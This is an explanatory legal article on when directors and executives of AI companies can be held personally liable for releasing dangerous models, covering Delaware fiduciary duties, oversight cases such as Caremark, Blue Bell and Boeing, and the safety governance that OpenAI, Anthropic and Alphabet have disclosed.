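# Personal liability of directors and executives of AI companies for releasing dangerous models

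## Who can be held responsible when an AI company releases a harmful model?

Directors and senior managers face personal liability when they can be sued or prosecuted in their own names, which puts their own money and sometimes their freedom at risk. This is the exception. When a product hurts someone, the defendant is usually the company that made it, and so far this has also been true of artificial intelligence. *Corporate Governance 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Baker McKenzie (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026), lists the claims that private plaintiffs and governments have brought against AI developers: copying data without permission, misleading customers and investors, discriminating against job applicants, and launching defective products that allegedly induced violence, suicide and addiction. According to the guide, directors and officers are not normally liable for their companies'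 violations unless they took a direct part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their duty to supervise.

Much of the relevant law concerns those two exceptions. The act in question is usually the release of a model to customers or the public. The harm may come from a user who misuses the model, or from a misaligned model, which behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The rules are mostly old and general. Courts developed them in disputes about railcars, film executives and ice cream, and have barely begun to apply them to AI.

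### The company as a separate person

A corporation is a legal person. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, founders who file a certificate with the state become "a body corporate", which can own property, sign contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. In *Cedric Kushner Promotions, Ltd. v. Don King* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court said the basic purpose of incorporation is to create a legal entity distinct from the people who formed it, and treated an employee and a corporation as different persons even when the employee is the sole owner.

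Delaware law comes up often because American courts judge directors' duties by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware.

Limited liability follows from the company's separate legal identity. It protects shareholders, though people often assume it protects more. If the company cannot pay its debts, creditors cannot collect from its shareholders, who lose at most what they invested. Shareholders are still liable, in the words of the Delaware Code, "by reason of their own conduct or acts", and limited liability does not excuse anyone else's wrongs either. A delivery driver who runs a red light is liable to the injured pedestrian even though the employer is liable too, and the same principle applies to a chief executive.

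A chief executive is not liable for other people's wrongs merely because of the position. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that an employer is ordinarily liable for its employees' torts (civil wrongs that cause injury), and that the employer is the corporation, not its owner or officers. So if an engineer carelessly disables a safety filter, an injured user may have a claim against the engineer and the company, but a claim against the chief executive has to be based on something the chief executive did.

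Directors and officers run a corporation. Directors sit on the board, which under the *General Corporation Law* manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Officers, or executives, are the senior managers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The board usually appoints them, and the bylaws or a board resolution set their duties. An outside director typically attends a handful of meetings a year and learns about the company from management's reports, while an officer works there every day and may have personally approved the model's release. One person can hold both positions, as chief executives usually do, and the law may then treat that person differently in each role.

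### What directors and officers owe

*The Delaware Way*, a guide on Delaware's website, describes two fiduciary duties that directors owe the company and its stockholders. Fiduciary duties bind people who manage other people's property. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. They need not read everything, but they must review the material information and not accept management's account blindly. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. They must not make the company break the law for profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to keep it compliant.

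Officers owe the same duties as directors. The Delaware Supreme Court first said so expressly in its 2009 decision *Gantler v. Stephens*, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's note of the same name. Directors and officers owe these duties to the company, not to the public, so a person harmed by a chatbot cannot sue the board for breaching them.

Delaware courts are reluctant to second-guess directors even when the right plaintiff sues. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that a board without a conflict of interest acted properly. To overcome the presumption, according to Open Casebook's *Aronson v. Lewis*, stockholders must produce some evidence that the board was uninformed, acted in bad faith or had an aim other than the company's interests. The presumption holds even if the decision turns out badly. The same rule applies to a board's decision to release a model. If the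 directors read the test results, asked questions and honestly thought the release was good for the company, a court applying the rule would not ask whether the decision was wise.

The standard for a breach of care is also forgiving, since ordinary carelessness is not enough. *The Delaware Way* sets the standard at gross negligence, a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. The rationale is that stockholders would not want directors to avoid honest risks.

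The clearest example of crossing that line is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), which Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints. Jerome Van Gorkom, who ran the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, worked out a sale of the company at $55 a share, or about $690 million. He called a special board meeting for the next day and gave the directors a twenty-minute oral presentation. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and the chief financial officer told the board that his figures were not a valuation of the company. The board approved the sale, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not an informed business judgment and ruled against the directors.

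Open Casebook describes Smith v. Van Gorkom as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of care, and doubts that a court would do the same on those facts today. The complaint concerned how the directors approved the sale of the company, not whether $55 a share was too low. The nearest AI equivalent would be a board that approved a release in twenty minutes without seeing the safety tests.

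Under the Delaware Code, board members are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A director with no technical background can therefore rely on the safety team's report unless the director has reason to think it unreliable. The provision does not mention any such protection for officers.

The business judgment rule applies to decisions, not to failures to act. A shareholder who claims that the board never looked at safety has to prove a breach of the oversight duty, which requires showing bad faith.

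### From carelessness to bad faith

Lawyers grade fault by the defendant's state of mind. The clearest definitions are in the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute of 1962 that many states have drawn on. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a report for the U.S. Congress, sets out its five levels, and the American Law Institute (2021), which wrote the code, records the Supreme Court using several of the same definitions. Gross negligence, the Delaware civil standard, fits roughly between two of them. Suppose a chief executive approves the release of a model, and a user then employs it to shut down a hospital's computers. From the least blame to the most, the levels are:

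- Strict liability: the executive's state of mind is irrelevant.
- Negligence: the executive did not see the risk but should have, for example by asking whether anyone had tested the model for hacking.
- Gross negligence: the executive fell drastically short of reasonable care, say by releasing a powerful model with no tests at all.
- Recklessness: the executive knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead regardless.
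- Knowledge: the executive was aware that harm of this kind was practically certain.
- Purpose: the executive wanted it to happen.

Terms for fault have somewhat different meanings in different areas of law. Under the Model Penal Code, even negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, while in an ordinary injury suit a lesser lapse is enough.

Bad faith, the standard that matters most in suits against directors, is harder to place on this ladder because it concerns a person's attitude to a duty, while the other levels mostly concern attitudes to a risk or a harm. The leading definition comes from a 2006 case about the Walt Disney Company, also in Open Casebook, in which shareholders challenged the hiring of Michael Ovitz as president and the severance he received when he left. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors and defined bad faith. Intending to harm the company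 plainly qualifies, while gross negligence alone never does. The court held that bad faith also includes a level of fault between these two, "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities".

The court approved three examples: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break binding statutes or regulations (as opposed to voluntary commitments), and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty to act.

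A board that knows it should read the safety reports and decides not to is in a much worse legal position than one that reads an alarming report, argues about it and releases the model anyway, even if the risk was smaller in the first case. The second board may have judged terribly, but that is not in itself bad faith.

### Charter clauses that take away damages

The difference between gross negligence and bad faith matters because it usually affects what directors have to pay. *Van Gorkom* sharply raised the price of directors' liability insurance, according to Open Casebook, and the Delaware legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of the corporate code. That section lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter, which frees directors from paying damages to the company or its stockholders for breach of fiduciary duty. Such clauses are now standard.

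Under the Delaware Code, a charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that brought the person an improper benefit. These exceptions leave little besides carelessness for the clause to cover. The Disney court relied on this structure when it reasoned that treating gross negligence as bad faith would eliminate the protection the legislature had granted.

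Until August 2022, only directors could have this protection. A charter can now also cover certain senior officers, including the president, chief executive and chief financial officer, as the National Law Review notes. Saul Ewing's *Amendment to Delaware Law Allows Corporations to Extend Liability Protections*, a law firm's note, gives two reasons for the change: people who were both director and officer increasingly found themselves protected only as directors, and a growing number of class actions named officers as defendants.

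However, the legislature allowed a clause to protect officers only in direct suits, where stockholders sue for a loss of their own, such as a bad price in a merger. The protection does not cover derivative suits, where a stockholder sues on the company's behalf.

The derivative suit matters most for a harmful release, because fines, settlements and lost customers are losses to the company first, and stockholders suffer them only through the value of their shares. If a chief executive who also sits on the board approves a dangerous release with gross negligence but no bad faith, the exculpation clause would remove damages in a derivative suit for what that person did as a director, but not for what they did as an officer. At least in theory, this makes an AI company's officers easier to hold liable than its outside directors.

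An exculpation clause removes only liability for damages, so a court can still issue an injunction. It also does not cover conduct from before the clause took effect. Most important for AI, it limits only liability "to the corporation or its stockholders", so it does not stop an injured user, a state attorney general or a prosecutor from bringing a case.

### Four routes to a person

A plaintiff or prosecutor can pursue a director or executive in four main ways. The first is a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. After ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, a stockholder brought such a suit against two executives and the directors. Any money recovered in a derivative suit belongs to the company, so the families of the dead would have to sue separately.

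People injured by a model would sue a director or officer directly, and the suit would depend on whether that person took part in the wrong. In New York courts, directors and officers are not liable for the company's torts just because they hold office, but those who commit or take part in a tort are liable to the people it injures, even if the act was also the company's. Delaware's approach is similar. Morris James' *Superior Court Explains When Officer Is Liable For Tort* summarises a 2015 ruling there that an officer is not liable merely for knowing of the wrong, but can be liable for encouraging or directing it without carrying it out.

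States can also bring civil actions, often under consumer-protection statutes, and what the state must prove about the defendant's mind depends on the statute. Criminal prosecution carries the highest stakes because it can end in prison. Foster explains that federal courts normally read a guilty-mind requirement into a criminal statute, typically at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal. For "public welfare" offenses, however, the prosecution may not have to prove even that knowledge.

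| Route | Who brings it | State of mind required | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit | A shareholder, on the company's behalf | For directors with an exculpation clause, bad faith or disloyalty; for officers, gross negligence can be enough | The company |
| Direct suit by the injured | The injured person or the family | Depends on the tort; negligence can be enough if the executive took part in the wrong | The plaintiff |
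| Civil action by a state | Usually the attorney general | Depends on the statute | Usually the state, as penalties; sometimes the victims, as restitution |
| Prosecution | Federal or state prosecutors | Usually knowledge or intent; for some public-welfare offenses, none | The government, as fines; sometimes the victims, as restitution |

Whoever receives the money, the company or its insurer often pays it on the individual's behalf.

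A claim through one route can also support a claim through another. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, the legal scholar Petrin describes an "outside in" effect, in which a win by injured people against an AI company can serve as a red flag, a warning that its directors and officers must take seriously. Ignoring it could strengthen a later claim by shareholders. This is mostly a prediction so far. Apart from passing remarks in one case, Petrin found no specific guidance from judges on what fiduciary duties require for AI.

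## When does a board's failure to oversee safety become bad faith?

A board's failure to oversee safety becomes bad faith when the directors make no real attempt to learn about the danger, or learn of it and knowingly do nothing. Directors who try and fail are not in bad faith, even if people die. Judges have said almost nothing about AI companies, so the details have to come from six Delaware decisions about a home health care company, a bank, an ice cream maker, a cancer drug developer, an airliner manufacturer and McDonald's. None of the six found a director liable. One approved a settlement, and the other five decided whether a lawsuit could go ahead.

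### Where the duty came from

For decades, Delaware law required directors to respond to warnings but not to look for them. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court said that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing.

The change came in a case about Caremark International's payments to doctors. The company provided treatments such as infusions and growth hormone through about ninety branches. It paid doctors for research and for monitoring patients, and some of those doctors referred patients to Caremark. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of patients on Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programs. After a four-year investigation, Caremark pleaded guilty to one felony and paid governments and insurers about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf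 to recover the loss.

In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor Allen only had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair, but he used the opinion to reinterpret the 1963 case. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise a company without information, so directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that would give them timely information about its performance and legal compliance. He left the level of detail to the board's business judgment. Directors unaware of wrongdoing would be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". Allen thought that making liability this hard to establish was good for shareholders, because it made capable people more willing to join boards while still pushing them to do the job.

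The Caremark directors would have passed this test easily. Lawyers reviewed the company's guide to contracts with doctors about once a year, a board committee handled ethics, and the auditor Price Waterhouse had found no material weakness in the company's controls. Experts had told the board that the payments were contestable but lawful. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that consisted of promises about future supervision. The stockholders' lawyers received $816,000 in fees.

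### Two ways to breach it

Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter*. A bank had paid $50 million in fines after its employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions. According to Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the decision should have comforted directors worried about wrongdoing that they knew nothing about. The court set out two ways to breach the duty, for which Vice Chancellor Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, later supplied convenient names:

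- An information-systems claim alleges that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls.
- A red-flags claim alleges that a system existed but the directors consciously failed to monitor it. Usually this means that warnings reached the board and the directors did not respond.

The bank's directors won because an outside auditor's report showed that they had approved compliance policies, assigned staff to carry them out and received periodic reports.

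Both claims require bad faith. Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care, but *Stone* placed it under the duty of loyalty, on the theory that a director who knowingly neglects the job is disloyal to the company. This helped plaintiffs because exculpation clauses, like the one Caremark's directors had planned to rely on, do not cover disloyalty. But plaintiffs now had to prove that directors knew they were neglecting their duties. In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), the court said a plaintiff must show "that the director knew he was so acting".

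If no warning reached the board, a court looks at whether the directors tried to ensure that a reasonable reporting system existed. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable* (2006) stressed that good-faith oversight will not always stop employees from committing crimes or causing large losses.

Directors rarely write down that they are ignoring their duties, so judges have to infer it, mostly from company records.

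### What Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards had not done

The two best-known successes for plaintiffs came on motions to dismiss, in which defendants ask the court to end a case before trial. At that stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's specific allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, so the courts' statements about these two boards rest on unproven allegations.

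Managers at Blue Bell, the ice cream maker, had years of warnings. From 2009, federal and state inspectors found condensation dripping into cartons, open containers of ingredients and, on one visit, a spider and its web nearby. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings do not mention listeria. The board met on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas health officials notified Blue Bell of positive samples, but did not discuss them. The company began its first recall four days later.

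The directors replied that Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspections, and that management often briefed them on operations. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that the stockholder was complaining about how well the controls worked. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine reversed that ruling for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court. He found that the manuals and inspections showed at best that management was following the rules, not that the board had any way of hearing about food safety. The briefings were not enough either, because managers discuss operations at nearly every board meeting of every company, and if that satisfied the duty, it would be "a chimera". Strine wrote that the law requires a board to make a good-faith effort, meaning that it must "try".

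Boeing's board faced the same kind of claim after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the oversight claim against the directors. These were the allegations that mattered most in the two cases:

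| | Blue Bell | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for safety | None | None; the audit committee handled risk but not airplane safety |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular discussion | No regular discussion |
| Duty of managers to report on safety | None | None; managers reported when they chose to |
| What managers knew | Repeated positive listeria tests and critical inspections | Employees' complaints about the safety of the 737 MAX |
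| What the board heard | A sanitation audit "went well" | Mostly favorable or strategic news |
| Response to the first disaster | The board left it to management | The board treated the first crash as an anomaly and put off an investigation |

Zurn found the allegations sufficient for both types of claim. The missing committee, agenda items and reporting rules supported the information-systems claim, and the directors' own statements suggested they knew a proper process should have existed. The red flag was the first crash, which came less than five months before the second. The directors knew about it, but according to the complaint they treated it largely as a public relations problem and left the plane's safety to management.

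Boeing's compliance with federal aviation rules did not protect its directors at this stage, just as food inspections had not protected Blue Bell's. The case settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. The money went to Boeing and the stockholders' lawyers. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to create an ombudsman for employees who do safety work.

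In both cases the stockholders first used a Delaware statute to obtain company records, then used what was missing from those records as evidence. Based on Boeing, Weil Gotshal (2021) therefore advised boards to oversee safety and to document that oversight in a form they can give to stockholders. An undocumented discussion does little to help a director at the pleading stage, because the court infers that a discussion missing from the minutes never took place.

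### Why mission-critical risks get closer scrutiny

Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" at Blue Bell. The company made almost nothing but ice cream, and it could survive only if customers trusted that its ice cream was safe to eat. Zurn said much the same about airplane safety at Boeing.

The label affects what a judge is willing to infer, but it does not change the required state of mind. A board can overlook a minor paperwork rule through simple inattention. Inattention is a less believable explanation when a board spends years without asking about the one danger that could destroy the company. Strine therefore allowed an inference of bad faith from a board's failure to make any effort to stay informed about an issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation".

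Regulation also affects how closely a board must oversee safety. Strine described at some length the food-safety rules that bound Blue Bell, and the *Clovis* court said explicitly that a board must exercise its oversight more rigorously when outside regulation governs mission-critical operations. Courts are more forgiving about ordinary business risk.

### A board that had the information

Clovis Oncology's directors, by contrast, had plenty of information. The company had no products on the market and depended heavily on a lung-cancer drug called Roci. The main measure of success in Roci's trial was the share of patients whose tumors shrank, and the protocol counted only responses confirmed by a later scan. According to the complaint, the company told investors that 60% of patients responded, a figure that included unconfirmed responses. In July 2015 the whole board signed a share prospectus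 containing that number, and the company raised more than $316 million. That autumn managers showed the directors a slide comparing Clovis's unconfirmed results with a competitor's confirmed ones, each labeled as such. Clovis's confirmed rate was between 28% and 34%. When the company published it in November, the share price fell 70%.

Clovis Oncology's board had spent hours discussing the drug, but the court held that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored red flags showing that the company was breaking the trial protocol and misleading regulators and the market. Walsh and Mozal (2019) note in *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* that this was the first oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss after *Marchand*.

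Something similar could happen with a model's safety tests. Suppose a developer's published policy counts a safeguard as adequate only if outside testers fail to break it, and the directors see a slide showing that the testers broke it. If the directors then approve a public statement that the model met the policy, they cannot defend themselves by pointing to the quality of their reporting system, because the slide reached them and proves they knew the safeguard had failed.

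### Officers have the duty too

Directors depend on officers for nearly everything they know about the company, but no Delaware court had expressly held that officers owe a duty of oversight until the Court of Chancery did so in the McDonald's case in 2023. Stockholders sued David Fairhurst, McDonald's global head of human resources from 2015 to 2019, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and harassed employees himself. The board had fired him for cause. Fairhurst argued that only directors owed a duty of oversight. Vice Chancellor Laster disagreed, partly because officers are much better placed than part-time directors to notice trouble.

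An officer's duty mostly covers that person's own area, which for the chief executive is the whole company. At an AI developer, the head of safety would have to make a good-faith effort to gather information about model testing, and would have to deal with serious warnings or report them upward. The chief financial officer would normally have no such duty, although Laster added that an especially egregious red flag might oblige an officer to speak up about a problem in someone else's area.

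Officers, too, breach their oversight duty only if they act in bad faith, with a possible exception. Laster discussed a 2010 ruling that officers must pass material information to their superiors or the board, and that they are liable if they fail to do so through gross negligence. An executive who left an alarming test result out of the board's briefing through extreme carelessness might therefore be liable even without bad faith.

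An officer may be liable in a case where the directors are not, for example if the officer hides a problem that the directors have no reason to suspect. Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors about five weeks after his ruling on Fairhurst, because the directors had responded to the warnings by hiring outside experts, revising the company's policy and expanding training.

Laster also cited a federal appeals decision about Tower Air, a bankrupt airline. The case is probably the closest precedent for an AI company's executives. The airline's director of safety had allegedly told officers about aircraft maintenance failures, and they did nothing. The court let the claim proceed, saying that bad faith was the only explanation for such passivity when "lives are on the line". A chief executive who receives a written warning from the head of safety, and neither answers it nor takes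 it to the board, would be in a similar position.

### What a board-level system for model safety would contain

No Delaware decision sets out what an AI developer's board must do. If courts carry over what they looked for at Blue Bell and Boeing, a reasonable system would include:

- A committee of directors with written responsibility for model safety, or regular time set aside for it at meetings of the full board.
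- A review before each major release, with the test results in the directors' hands early enough to read them.
- Written rules on what managers must report, such as dangerous capabilities found in testing, signs that a model is misaligned, failed safeguards and serious incidents after release. The rules should cover bad news in particular, since Blue Bell's managers passed on the favorable audit and kept the listeria results to themselves.
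- A way for the head of safety to reach directors without going through the chief executive. The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, on which both Allen and Laster relied, call for compliance staff to have this kind of direct access.
- Minutes that record what the directors asked and what management did about it.

The directors would not need to understand in detail how the model works, and they could still release a model with known risks. The system only has to ensure that they know about those risks when they decide.

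Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in May 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in November 2022. She also alleged that chief executive Sam Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety did not cause the previous board to dismiss Altman in 2023.

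Of the three leading developers, OpenAI has since disclosed the most formal arrangement. In September 2024 it announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until they had addressed its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee remained part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. A separate board ran the company that releases the models, and Kolter could attend its meetings as an observer.

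A plaintiff might argue that the operating company's board therefore has no safety committee of its own. *Marchand* suggests this argument would probably fail. Blue Bell also had a holding company above its ice cream business, with the same executives at both, and Strine agreed with the trial judge's decision to treat the two as one enterprise when analyzing the complaint.

Anthropic gave more of the work to managers. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company could deploy a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the report behind it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Unlike Blue Bell and Boeing, Anthropic required managers to report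 to the board on safety, though its policy did not create a board safety committee.

The bodies named in Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, consist of managers and staff. The board of Google's parent, Alphabet, oversaw major risks mainly through its Audit and Compliance Committee. In 2024 a shareholder proposal asked Alphabet to add AI to that committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal, saying that existing oversight was sufficient, and it failed. A year later, Alphabet settled a derivative suit over antitrust violations by agreeing to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. As written, Alphabet's arrangement is the least specific of the three. Alphabet also has the best argument that no single AI model is critical to its survival, because it earns most of its money from advertising.

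These disclosures describe powers and procedures, but a court would want to know how often the directors met, what they read and whether they ever sent anything back. Very little of that information is public.

### Why a weak system usually protects directors

An information-systems claim requires an utter failure, so almost any genuine system defeats it. Strine noted that plaintiffs usually lose because they have to concede that some relevant committee, reporting rule or outside monitor existed. He cited a 2015 case against General Motors' directors, which the court dismissed even though customers had died and the company had paid fines and damages. GM had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the plaintiffs thought it should have been better. Citigroup's directors also won dismissal after the bank lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, because the plaintiffs did not dispute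 that the bank had procedures to monitor risk.

Liability requires bad faith, and the existence of a committee that meets twice a year and reads short summaries, even if inadequate, suggests that the directors were trying. To hold them liable for the committee's quality, a judge would have to decide how good a reporting system should be, and Allen left that to the board. A committee that was written into a charter but never met would offer much less protection.

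Under this rule, a board that builds a thorough oversight system will receive more warnings, and each one is potential evidence in a red-flags claim. This could tempt directors to set up a system that barely meets the requirement to have one. That would be risky, however, because deliberately arranging not to hear bad news is itself close to the legal definition of bad faith.

### Is the threat to AI boards a serious one?

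Stockholders suing an AI developer would begin with *Marchand*. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides access to their models, and they have publicly warned that such models could cause catastrophes. Their directors would struggle to deny that safety is mission-critical, or to say that they had not thought of it. On this reading, an AI company's board has even less excuse for not discussing safety than Blue Bell's board had, since Blue Bell had never publicly warned of a comparable danger from listeria.

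The directors' lawyers would answer that courts almost never find bad faith. Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment, and Delaware judges have repeated the phrase since, including in *Marchand* and *Clovis*, where the plaintiffs won only the right to continue their cases. In 2025 a trial over similar claims against Meta's directors ended in a settlement on its second day.

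The stockholders seem right about how important safety is to these companies, but that alone does not prove bad faith. An information-systems claim looks weak against OpenAI or Anthropic, given what they have disclosed, and only somewhat stronger against Alphabet. It would be a more serious threat to a smaller developer whose board has never put model safety on its agenda. A red-flags claim is more plausible against the large companies. Their safety teams write detailed reports on what their models can do and how they misbehave, and if those reports reach the directors, a plaintiff may be able to show what each director knew.

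A plaintiff who argues that directors ignored warnings would have to explain which legal violations those warnings pointed to. Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing were subject to binding rules on contamination, clinical trials and airworthiness, respectively, but far fewer such rules apply to releasing an AI model.

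## Does releasing a dangerous model breach a duty if no law forbids it?

Releasing a dangerous model that no law forbids usually breaches no duty, provided the directors studied the danger and honestly thought the release was good for the company. Delaware courts never let directors choose to break the law, however profitable that would be, but give them wide freedom to take risks, including risks that fall mostly on other people. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026. The best guide is therefore a series of rulings about two banks, a coal company, a software maker and a failed investment.

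### Lawful risks at Citigroup and Goldman Sachs

Citigroup's stockholders alleged that its directors had ignored plain warnings, including bankruptcies among subprime lenders and falling credit ratings, before the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages. Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claim in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009). The warnings showed that the market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law. Chandler reasoned that deciding how much risk to take is the board's job, and that holding directors liable for doing it badly would "eviscerate the core protections of the business judgment rule".

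He did not rule out liability altogether. Richards, Layton & Finger, the law firm that represented the bank, wrote in *In re Citigroup* (2009) that the court had for the first time acknowledged a duty to oversee business risk, but had made a breach even harder to prove than in an ordinary oversight case.

Goldman Sachs's stockholders sued, claiming that the bank's bonuses encouraged employees to gamble with stockholders' money and to profit unethically at clients' expense. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in October 2011, in *In re Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*. He reasoned that most of the conduct was legal, whether or not it was ethical, so warnings about it were not red flags. He added that even if directors have a duty to monitor business risk, a judge cannot use that duty to decide how much risk is appropriate.

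An AI company's choice between releasing a model now and testing it for three more months looks like a decision of this kind.

### Why breaking the law is different

In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that Massey's managers had knowingly put production ahead of mine-safety law and that the directors had let them. The stockholders asked the Court of Chancery to block the company's sale to a competitor.

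Leo Strine, who later wrote the Blue Bell opinion, found the claim plausible, writing in 2011 that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful business, so a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal to it, even if the profits exceed the fines.

However, the stockholders lost the case that produced this leading statement of the rule. Strine refused to stop the sale, and once it went through, they could no longer sue on Massey's behalf. The court dismissed the case in 2017, according to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

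Skadden's *Caremark Developments* (2024), another law firm's note, still draws this distinction, sorting recent oversight claims into those about business risk and those about violations of law. In the second kind, directors lose their usual defense. Committees and detailed minutes help a board accused of failing to monitor a problem, but they are damaging evidence against a board that knew a plan was illegal and approved it.

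### SolarWinds and the missing statute

The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. SolarWinds sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. In 2020 Russian hackers were found to have hidden malicious code in its updates, which up to 18,000 customers may have installed. Stockholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack came to light, and that the company had tolerated lapses as basic as the password "solarwinds123".

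This resembled the complaint against Blue Bell's directors, and Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for such a company. He still dismissed the suit (Reynolds, 2022), partly because a board committee was responsible for cybersecurity. The committee had done little, but its existence meant that the board had not utterly failed to set up a system.

The other reason, which matters more here, is that the stockholders in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022) could not point to a law that SolarWinds had broken. They cited cybersecurity guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Glasscock did not think it imposed binding security requirements. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that the oversight claims that survived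 a motion to dismiss had generally involved violations of positive law. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in 2023.

Glasscock also gave weight to outside criminals having caused the harm. Much of the danger from AI models similarly depends on users misusing them. A stockholder could answer that SolarWinds never meant to let the hackers in, while an AI developer chooses to give strangers a dangerous capability. That difference is real, but the release would still not violate any law.

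### The 2026 ruling on bad investments

The investment bank B. Riley Financial committed $216.5 million to the 2023 buyout of Franchise Group, which owned retail chains and was led by a friend of B. Riley's founder. Months later, press reports described the friend as a co-conspirator in a fraud at a separate investment firm, which he denied. Franchise Group went bankrupt, B. Riley wrote down about $490 million, and a stockholder sued B. Riley's directors.

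Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the suit, *Marchner v. Riley*, in March 2026. She said that a stockholder must show that the directors knew of evidence that their own company was violating positive law, and deliberately ignored it. The complaint failed most parts of that test. The stockholder argued that the directors should have recognized the warnings, but the test requires actual knowledge. The warnings were falling projections, downgraded debt and doubtful collateral, which are business risks rather than violations of law. The fraud had happened at another company, whose compliance B. Riley's directors had no duty to monitor. When evidence of it emerged, they had two law firms investigate whether B. Riley was involved.

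*Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on the ruling, concludes that directors meet their obligations through a robust process, not perfect outcomes. The opinion's treatment of recklessness may matter more for AI companies. In discussing B. Riley's public statements, Will treated recklessness as a breach of the duty of care, not of loyalty. Most people who call a model's release irresponsible probably mean that it was reckless, in the sense that someone knowingly ran an unjustifiable risk. If recklessness is only a breach of the duty of care, an exculpation clause spares directors from paying damages for it.

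### How much danger can a board knowingly accept?

Suppose a developer's safety team tells the board that a new model could help a skilled attacker shut down hospital computers, and that the safeguards stop most attempts but not all. The company would lose its largest customers if it waited. The directors study the report for a day, question the people who wrote it and vote to release the model. No statute forbids the release. Six months later, an attacker uses the model and patients die.

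Under the existing cases, these directors have not breached their oversight duty. They had a reporting system and used it, and what they learned from it was that the model was dangerous, not that the company was breaking the law. The patients' deaths matter to this analysis only because of the losses they caused the company, and the patients' families would have to rely on other law.

Directors and officers can breach their duties even if no statute forbids the release. If nobody had read the report, the chief executive might be liable as an officer for gross negligence, though an exculpation clause would probably protect the directors. Directors who approved the release to raise the price of shares they were about to sell would breach their duty of loyalty.

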